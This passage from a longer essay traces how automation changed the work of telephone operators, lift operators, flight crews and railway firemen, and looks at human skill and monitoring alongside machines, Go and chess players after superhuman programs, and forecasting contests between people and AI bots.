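|---|---|---|
| Both tasks manual | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Only switching automatic | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Both tasks automatic | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

In the illustration, automating switching alone makes the activity more expensive, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. This happens whenever β exceeds α/2. Automating everything cuts running costs, but the firm must buy new equipment for every activity. The model assumes that mismatched methods are costly. AT&T's long list of changes suggests that they were, although nobody has measured β.

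Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, the size of the market largely determined when it did so. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to this number, so a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much from automation. This probably overstates how fast the cost rises, since most pairs of subscribers never call each other. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the United States rose about tenfold, but the number of calls rose only about sixfold. Still, large cities had more to gain from automation because their calls had to pass through more operators.

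The order in which cities converted fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of smaller ones. Santa Catalina, the last to change, had about 2,000 residents.

AT&T had a financial incentive to automate, although being a regulated monopoly might have weakened its reasons to cut costs. Regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment, and telephone companies often raised their prices when they introduced dialling. Countries with state-run telephone services were just as slow to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991.

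### The tasks that operators kept

The telephone network grew so quickly that the number of operators kept rising for at least a decade after AT&T began to automate.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Operators with other employers | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
| Young white American-born women, as a share of telephone-industry operators | 72 per cent | 69 per cent | 59 per cent | 28 per cent |
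| Married people, as a share of telephone-industry operators | 8 per cent | 12 per cent | 23 per cent | 40 per cent |

In AT&T's system, 32 per cent of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The national total of operators therefore did not show the large losses in the places that had converted. In smaller cities, conversion cut the number of operators by nearly half.

The machines of this period replaced operators only on local calls. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and served subscribers who did not yet have a dial. This work was more complicated than connecting local calls, so telephone companies kept more of their experienced operators and hired far fewer beginners. Hotels, hospitals and large firms also hired operators for their own switchboards. As fewer young women joined, a job that had mostly employed women under 26 became one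 for older women.

### What happened to the women

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how the change to dial affected women's employment. Their comparison was possible because similar cities converted at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in 1924, while Lowell, a manufacturing town ten miles away, changed in 1939. The main analysis covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where telephone companies usually converted every subscriber at once. Of these, 261 converted before the 1940 census. Feigenbaum and Gross compared changes in employment between censuses in cities that had converted and cities that had not, allowing for differences in population. They found no sign that young women's employment was already changing differently in cities that were about to convert.

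They focused on white American-born women aged 16 to 25, because AT&T recruited mainly from this group and hired no Black operators until after 1940. After a city converted, the number of these women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent, which eliminated about 2 per cent of the group's jobs. A much larger share of young women than that had started their working lives as operators, because as many as 40 per cent of operators left each year.

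Young women who reached working age after the conversion were about as likely to have a job as those before them. The conversion raised their employment rate by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, from an average of about 40 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 per cent of young women in the group. A fall of that size is just within the interval, so it remains possible that every lost job left one fewer woman in work.

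More of these women became secretaries and typists, who earned about as much as operators, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. Restaurant work grew most among those aged 16 to 20. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. In the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment did fall after conversion.

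Women who were already operators did worse. Many changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to follow in census records. The researchers used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where relatives had attached census records to each woman's page. This gave them about 27,000 records of operators linked from one census to the next. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

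Operators whose city converted were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be telephone-company operators at the next census. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, conversion raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards.

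These averages understate the harm to women who wanted to stay, because many young operators would have left within ten years anyway. In a government survey of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less than before.

The results for later cohorts are encouraging, but offices and restaurants were hiring when telephone companies stopped. If AI takes over clerical work and customer service at the same time, people who lose jobs in one will find it harder to move to the other. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone automation directly affected a smaller share of employment than AI might.

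### Whether automatic lifts were ready in 1900

Miller (2026), in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, agrees that about 25 years passed between the first lift that could run itself and the first office tower with such lifts, but he denies that a 1945 strike in New York closed the gap. In the popular story, automatic lifts were ready by 1900, but frightened passengers kept operators in work until the strike ended the job. Miller used to tell this story but now thinks it is not quite true. Gizmodo tells a version in which the strike changed everything, and compares passengers' fears with today's unease about driverless cars.

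By 1901, push-button lifts were good enough for private houses but not for busy office buildings. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes a household model that the manufacturer Otis was selling by then. Otis promised in its brochure that a child could operate it safely. But lifts of this kind answered only one call at a time, and they stopped level with the floor reliably only at fairly low speeds.

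| Approximate date | Type of lift | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Push-button lift for houses | Passengers pressed a button, and opened and closed the doors |
| 1924 | "Signal control" for busy buildings | An operator pressed the floor buttons and worked the doors |
| 1926 | "Collective control" for buildings with less traffic | Passengers pressed buttons, and opened and closed the doors |
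| 1950 | Electronic control for busy offices | Passengers pressed buttons |

Before 1924, operators in fast lifts had to judge when to stop as floor numbers blurred past. Signal control then automated that judgement. According to *Otis Elevator Company*, a history of the firm, it let lifts stop accurately from twice the speed possible under manual control, which made taller buildings worth constructing. Each car still had an operator, so automating the most skilled part of the job may have increased the number of operators by making it profitable to build more lifts.

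Otis also designed a lift in 1925 that needed no operator and could pick up several passengers on one trip. Gray reports that owners usually did not use it in buildings with heavy traffic. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and Gray suggests that the powered doors of the time may have been unsafe without an operator. Some busy buildings had lifts that used an operator at rush hours and ran automatically for the rest of the day.

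Owners already had a financial reason to remove operators. In 1927 an Otis representative estimated that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. But busy offices still lacked a way to manage several lifts at rush hour without operators. Otis later sold an electronic system that sent more cars up in the morning and down at the end of the day. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that the system cost only 2.5 per cent more to install than lifts with operators. Otis said that it made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time.

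### Passengers' fears, unions and building rules

The best evidence that passengers' fears mattered comes from the 1950s, when the technical obstacles had mostly gone. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 report in *The New Yorker* that most lifts going into New York's big new buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until owners believed tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". To help passengers get used to riding alone, Westinghouse and Otis introduced lifts that played recorded instructions. Fear probably kept some operators in work for a few more years, but it cannot explain most of the delay since 1900.

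The strike is a poor explanation for the end of the job. In September 1945, 11,000 lift operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, according to the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945). On the fifth day, both sides agreed to arbitration. The operators' union had already led strikes in 1934 and 1936, according to 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, and another strike in 1943 left thousands of office workers at Radio City climbing the stairs. The 1945 strike may have made owners more eager to automate, but five years later the city still had 35,000 lift operators.

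Strikes show that the union had bargaining power, but they don't show that its contracts kept operators in automatic lifts. The 1954 report assumed that owners could remove operators as soon as tenants were ready, which suggests that neither contracts nor building rules generally prevented this, though other cities may have been different.

The number of lift operators in New York fell to 10,000 by 1963, a decline of about 9 per cent a year. The figures come from Thomas Shortman, the president of the operators' union, in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The decline was not faster partly because old buildings were expensive to convert. The Empire State Building, which had 100 operators, planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 people. Its managers expected to recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of about $6,000 a year for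 each operator dismissed.

### Why the two jobs declined differently

Telephone companies could divide operators' work into tasks and give them to different people. When machines took over local calls, an exchange immediately needed fewer operators, and those who remained could answer enquiries or set up long-distance calls for a whole city. The job shrank as the machines spread to more towns and took over more tasks.

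Each lift car in service needed an operator on board, whether the operator judged every stop or only pressed buttons, so automating the hardest part of the job saved the owner no wages. Once the doors and the handling of rush-hour traffic were automated too, operators mainly provided reassurance and company, and an owner could save a full wage for each one who left. A job like this can go through several rounds of automation without losing workers and then disappear quickly.

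Even reassuring passengers did not always require an operator in every lift. By 1963 some New Yorkers worried about crime in lifts without operators, and some young women refused to enter an empty one. A few newer buildings responded by installing cameras so a doorman in the lobby could watch the lifts.

The few remaining lift operators mostly work where someone values their presence or the lift is historic. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes protests over a plan to reassign two dozen operators from five of New York's deepest underground stations. At Churchill Downs, home of the Kentucky Derby, lift attendants give visitors directions and discreetly check their wristbands.

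## Flight crews and the human as monitor

An airliner's autopilot does most of the flying on a typical trip, while the pilots monitor it and stand ready to take over. Airlines have paid people to supervise automatic equipment for decades, but cockpit crews have become smaller. Around 1950, a long-distance airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Today an airliner has two pilots, with extra pilots on the longest flights so that they can take turns resting.

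### From five people to two

| Post | Main work | What replaced it | When most airlines dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanged messages with the ground, often in Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | Late 1940s and 1950s |
| Navigator | Worked out the aircraft's position over oceans, partly from the stars | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements | 1960s and early 1970s |
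| Flight engineer | Watched and adjusted the engines, fuel and electrical systems | Automatic control of these systems and computer displays of faults | From the 1980s, as older aircraft retired |

Pilots took over what remained of each job. The flight engineer's post also depended on regulation. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a chronology of the dispute over crew size. The DC-6 airliner entered service in 1947 with a cockpit for two. After a series of accidents, pilots and flight engineers asked for a third crew member on four-engined aircraft. Airlines replied that domestic flights no longer needed any of the engineer's old duties, such as repairs at remote airfields. In 1948 regulators sided with the crews and required a flight engineer on any airliner with a certified take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

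The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to judge crew size by workload. Manufacturers could then eliminate the flight engineer by designing a cockpit that two people could manage. The FAA approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Union contracts kept a third person in some of these aircraft anyway. In 1970 a federal arbitration panel required three-person crews on United's 737s until the next contract expired, and three other airlines followed. A year later, an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly 737s with two-person crews because its routes had little traffic and good weather. By 1979 only United and Western still used three.

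### The dispute over the third crew member

In August 1980 the FAA approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, the government averted a walkout in March 1981 through an agreement that led to a presidential task force. The task force's three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general.

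ALPA argued that a third person relieved the pilots when the workload was heavy, helped watch for other aircraft and covered for a pilot who fell ill. It also doubted that the new automatic equipment was as reliable as manufacturers claimed. Manufacturers and airlines answered that the equipment left the third person with too little to do, and that a bored colleague could distract the pilots. Individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

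The task force compared 230 accidents on American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It counted 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
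| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Crew-related rates were lower for two-person crews when measured by departures but lower for three-person crews when measured by hours, because flights with three-person crews lasted about twice as long on average, as the table implies. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports.

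Other evidence was mixed too. In voluntary reports to a NASA safety database, two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported noticing a near-collision in time to avoid it, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. However, accident investigators studied 12 approaches by three-person crews that ended in accidents and found that the third member had warned of a deviation in only two. Their sample excluded any flight on which a warning had prevented an accident.

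The task force concluded that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety", either on the DC-9-80 or on the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310. It thought airlines should remove distractions, for example by keeping cabin problems away from the pilots. It also judged two-person crews to be at least as safe as three-person crews, but its figures could not prove this. There were so few crew-related accidents that a modest benefit from the third person could have gone unnoticed.

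Airlines then flew the new aircraft with two pilots, and in 1989 the Boeing 747-400 extended the practice to the largest jets. Flight engineers kept working on older models until airlines retired those planes.

### Why two pilots remain

A three-person crew still has two working members if one falls ill. In a two-person crew, the remaining pilot must fly and land alone, and a single pilot would have no replacement. McLucas and colleagues found 59 cases of incapacitation on American airliners between 1971 and 1980, none of which led to a fatal accident. One safeguard was a rule that a pilot should take control if the other failed to respond properly to two spoken messages.

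A second pilot also shares the work in an emergency. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA and the FAA tested this in a simulator by comparing different crew arrangements, including a normal crew of two. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* reports that lone pilots dropped tasks, used checklists less and had an unacceptable workload. But the researchers also reported that pilots overcame the equipment failures in every crew arrangement, although working alone made it harder. ALPA, which has an interest in the result, leaves the pilots' success out of its summary.

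The law also sets a minimum crew. Manufacturers must show that the proposed crew can handle the workload, and a separate American rule requires at least two pilots on scheduled airline flights, however easy the aircraft is to fly. In September 2026 the FAA tightened the rules for some smaller jets too, ending a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number affected at about 1,250. The agency cited safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Industry groups questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

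Pilots' unions are campaigning to keep the two-pilot minimum. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), whose member unions represent about 16.5 million people, joined the campaign. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes ALPA's president as saying that passengers would not accept a lone pilot. The president is an interested party making a prediction, but an airline that lost passengers' trust could lose more in fares than it saved in wages. Airlines also have reason to be cautious about liability. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline can generally limit its damages after a fatal crash only if it shows that it was not negligent, which would be harder if it had recently removed a pilot.

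### The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

Airbus and Dassault Aviation have promoted a smaller change than removing a pilot altogether. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* describes their proposal, which would keep two pilots on board but let one rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Some long flights could then operate with two pilots instead of three or four. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and uses "single-pilot operations" for flights with only one pilot on board.

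The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas. This included simulator experiments by Dutch and German aerospace centres on normal flights and equipment failures, which *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluates. In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, the evidence could not show that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce included incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of a colleague to check the pilot's work.

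This standard of proof was stricter than the one the American task force had applied. The task force accepted two-person crews in 1981 after the accident record showed no clear difference between crews of two and three. In 2025 EASA did not accept a single pilot because the research could not establish that one was as safe as two. However, the task force could draw on more than 19 million departures by American jets with two-person crews. Airlines have no comparable record with one pilot at the controls of a large jet.

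EASA will reconsider single-pilot operations only when manufacturers have developed and tested a "smart cockpit". According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the cockpit would have to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic backup. A backup that could land safely after the pilot collapsed would weaken the case for having a second pilot, and eventually the case for having any pilot.

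EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, as Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) then listed the research as complete and the work on smart-cockpit rules as on hold. A fully revised plan, due around the end of 2026, will apply from 2027. Work on other uses of AI in aviation has continued. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne in September 2026 while EASA prepared more specific rules for them.

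### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Keeping a person in the cockpit helps only if that person can do what the machine cannot. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes this difficult. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes but also used examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge argued that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures tend to produce unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than normal after a long period of using less. Control skills and the ability to recall how the process works both deteriorate without practice. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of operators who monitored automation was relying on skills learned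 in manual work, which later generations would never have done.

Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing. Manual operators in some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, whereas a monitor may have to act within seconds. Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even a motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

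Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its crew needs regular practice, either at the controls or in a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, because operators have the fewest chances to learn from real failures. More than three decades later, the accident researcher Barry Strauch judged her ironies still unresolved (Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*).

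### What happens to pilots' skills

In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the aviation research the best-established model of how automation affects skill. But Casner's group did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so the study cannot measure how much skill each pilot had lost.

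Hand-flying skills can also decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 shows how these problems can combine. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

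France's accident investigation bureau reported in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action could seem to make things worse. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either. A resting pilot on an extended minimum-crew flight might also have to make sense of an emergency that had already begun.

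Regulators have responded unevenly. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up this skill. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but that rule does not require them to practise diagnosing a failed instrument.

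Employers may also have less reason to pay for practice as machines improve. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff and automated system both look for errors. With a weaker system, the organisation catches 86.8 per cent of errors in normal operation and 75 per cent when the system first fails. With a better system, it stops paying for routine practice, and catches 99.3 per cent in normal operation but only 21.5 per cent when the system fails. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real staff, but they show how cutting practice can save money overall and still leave people unprepared.

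### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

Railway firemen kept their posts after their main task had disappeared. On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and tended the boiler, and he also helped the driver watch for signals. Diesel locomotives had no fire to feed, but a 1937 agreement between American railways and the firemen's union required a fireman on most diesels weighing more than 90,000 pounds. Like the 80,000-pound rule for airliners, the agreement based crew size on weight.

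The union argued that the fireman was a second lookout and could step in if the driver collapsed. ALPA later made the same arguments for the third crew member. The railways said they were paying for unnecessary work. In 1962 a presidential commission recommended removing firemen from freight and yard diesels. On many freight trains a brakeman already rode in the cab and could keep a lookout, and a "dead-man" control could stop the train if the driver let go.

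Congress imposed binding arbitration in 1963 to prevent a national rail strike. That November the arbitrators allowed railways to eliminate up to 90 per cent of firemen's posts in freight and yard work. Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or left. Disputes continued until an agreement in 1972 phased out most of the remaining posts and kept some firemen as trainee drivers.

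### When a monitor still makes a difference

The fireman might still see a signal that the driver missed, but others could do much of his remaining work, and stopping a train is usually safe. An airliner's second pilot is harder to replace, because someone must land the aircraft if the first pilot cannot. Pilots also have authority over the flight, since either can disconnect the autopilot and the captain can divert or refuse to take off.

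Pilots who monitor automation make flying safer only if they prevent more accidents than they cause. Suppose automation fails dangerously on 100 out of 10 million flights. If pilots notice 80 per cent of the failures in time and recover from 90 per cent of those, they prevent 72 accidents. If their own mistakes cause 10, there are 62 fewer accidents overall. Now suppose better automation reduces the failures to 10, but pilots have less practice and notice only half of them in time. If they still recover from 90 per cent of those, they prevent four or five accidents, while their own mistakes still cause 10.

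Real pilots also make many small corrections that never appear in accident figures, and automation can limit the damage from their mistakes. The example still shows how human monitors can come to add more risk than they remove while their job, legal duties and pay stay the same. A rule that requires a person to be present, in a cockpit or overseeing an AI system, cannot prevent this unless it also ensures that the person has the practice, information and time to act.

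The strongest test compares similar operations with and without the monitor. Airlines could do this for the third crew member because some flew the 737 with three people while others flew it with two. For the second pilot on large airliners, they have only simulator studies and records of cases where one pilot had to take over from the other.

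## Chess players, Go players and forecasters against AI

Airline pilots can lose skills when a machine does their work for them, but chess and Go players still choose every move themselves in games between people, long after programs overtook them. They can also study the programs' play between games. W. H. Ward believed that competition from steam spurred improvements in sailing ships. If a superior rival does have that effect, chess and Go players have had both a reason to improve and a way to do it. Forecasters now face similar competition in work that companies and governments pay for.

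### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Other programs stronger than any person followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how people responded. It covers more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, drawn only from the first 60 moves of each game.

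They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, another program that plays better than people. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position, then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality of the human move is

100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

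The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AI overtook people. The average score of most moves was about 0.6 points higher. That is a small gain on one move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. A player who improved by 0.6 points on all 30 would lose roughly 18 percentage points less of their chance of winning during the opening.

The estimate adjusts for each player's usual standard, so the departure of weaker professionals cannot easily explain the rise. But every professional gained access to the new programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. AI is still the most likely cause, because the change was abrupt and followed decades of stability. KataGo's win rates also assume very strong play by both sides, so they may understate the practical value of a move that would confuse a human opponent.

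Shin and colleagues attribute an important part of the improvement to novel moves. They define a novel move as the first move in a game that creates a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. After 2016, players made novel moves earlier in the game. These moves had previously scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, but the gap shrank to about 0.09.

However, each game has only one such move, about one in 60 of the moves studied. An extra gain of 0.5 points on one move in 60 raises the average by less than 0.01 points, so novel moves directly account for very little of the overall improvement. They may have helped indirectly, if experimenting with new openings taught players to choose better moves later. The study leaves open whether novelty caused the improvement.

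### Did the players memorise the machine's moves?

About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice. When Shin's group excluded these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. This is some evidence against memorisation but does not rule it out, because a player might have memorised a move that another program ranked first or that KataGo ranked a close second.

Later moves are a better test. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had followed a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game, so players could seldom rely on an exact sequence they had learned. Moves 21 to 50 still improved. So did the moves players made immediately after an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a player who had memorised only that line would no longer know what to do.

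The researchers also checked whether players had copied their new openings from AI. They generated 600,000 moves by having the program play against itself and added them to the records as if they came before AlphaGo's victory, so that any opening copied from these games would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Professionals had therefore learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions. For example, they may have learned which areas of the board the programs rate highest, without being able to calculate as the programs do. Carburettor makers similarly used knowledge from fuel injection to improve their old product.

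The evidence is less clear on whether the threat itself made players work harder. Lee said after his defeat that AlphaGo had made him realise "I must study Go more", which fits the sailing-ship effect. But within about a year, AI also gave professionals a far better way to learn, and their play improved after both events. They might have improved just as much if a friendly expert as strong as the AI had taught them.

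### When people stopped adding strength to chess engines

In chess, people also tried working with computers. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, some of the world's best players competed with computer assistance in León, Spain, from 1998 to 2002. Eight larger online tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008. In this format, which players called freestyle chess, a person could use any computer help during the game. A human and computer playing together became known as a "centaur".

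Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 performances by these teams with 849 by chess programs (engines) playing alone in the same years. He analysed the games with Stockfish 4, a newer engine than any the contestants had used. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have supplied about half of the best performances.

The teams did much better when he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's choice of move, taking 42 of the top 50 places and 85 of the top 100. When he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams had slightly less than half of the best results.

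The difference in thinking time complicates the comparison. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for a game, plus 15 to 30 seconds for each move. Most of the engines with the smallest errors played in matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves alone. With equal time, the teams might have beaten the engines on errors too. But a team could consult several engines and choose among their suggestions, so some of its strength may have come from extra computing rather than from the person.

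Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) summarises a discussion on a computer chess forum about what people could still add to a chess engine's play. The participants thought that people still had some advantages, such as knowing an opposing program's prepared openings and setting a trap in them, but that they needed time to improve on the engine's choice and could make it worse if they hurried. Some thought that people no longer helped at 90 minutes a game but still did in correspondence chess, where players may have a day or more for each move.

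*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article in the ICGA Journal, gives an example from slow play, an opening move that its author prepared for a game against the Russian correspondence champion. Both people and engines had overlooked the move because it seemed to lose a piece in a quick search. The author thought of the idea and used a computer to confirm that it worked. A faster computer or a longer search might have found the move without him, and engines have become much stronger since the freestyle tournaments. A 2019 essay in The New Atlantis described people as far behind the best programs.

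The evidence from after 2008 is mainly opinions and individual games, so it doesn't show exactly when people stopped helping engines. It does suggest that they stopped helping in fast games first. To add strength, a person had to notice something the engine had missed and avoid overruling it when it was right.

Experiments in other fields found a similar pattern. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so people may since have lost their advantage in some tasks.

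### Chess as a contest between people

Professional chess could survive without centaurs (teams of a human and an engine) because tournament organisers bar players from consulting an engine during a game. In 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's victory, Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for the world championship and a prize fund of $2.5 million. An engine running on a phone could have beaten either of them, but the match was held to see which of the two people would win.

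As in the market for mechanical watches, customers in this niche are not paying for the best performance. The niche also depends on proof that players choose their own moves, since a game loses its value as a contest if one player secretly gets moves from an engine. Organisers therefore have to search players and look for suspicious patterns in their moves.

Engines threaten professional chess but also help it. Players use them to prepare, and broadcasters show their evaluations so that amateurs can see who is winning. Some engines have their own followers. The New Atlantis quotes one explanation for Leela Chess Zero's popularity, that it "plays superhuman chess in a human way". Audiences could conceivably come to prefer engine games, though they had not abandoned human ones by 2024.

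Chess professionals still decide their own games, but they have lost much of their authority over what counts as a good move. Commentators and players now check a champion's moves against an engine, much as Shin's group used KataGo to judge Go professionals. Professional play can also employ only a limited number of people, because adding thousands of weaker players doesn't make a contest more interesting to most spectators.

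### How forecasting tournaments compare people with AI

A forecaster's client usually wants the most accurate probability and has little reason to care whether a person produced it. The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested people against AI on questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Most competing bots are language models inside a program that guides them through research with prompts and search tools. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes this setup.

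In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters with strong records on Metaculus answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones could not affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, it used each team's median forecast. The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

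For an event that happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the professionals gave the event a 60 per cent chance and the bots gave it 50 per cent, the bots score about −18 points. If the event does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities that each team gave to "no", which are 40 and 50 per cent, and the bots score about +22. An average of zero over many questions means that the teams did equally well.

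The table combines these results with the summer figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column converts each average into probabilities for an event that happened.

| Season | Professionals' average lead, in points per question | Bots' equivalent probability if professionals gave 50 per cent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 44.7 per cent | Yes |
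| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | 45.7 per cent | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 41.9 per cent | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 40.9 per cent | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 49.4 per cent | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 49.9 per cent | No |

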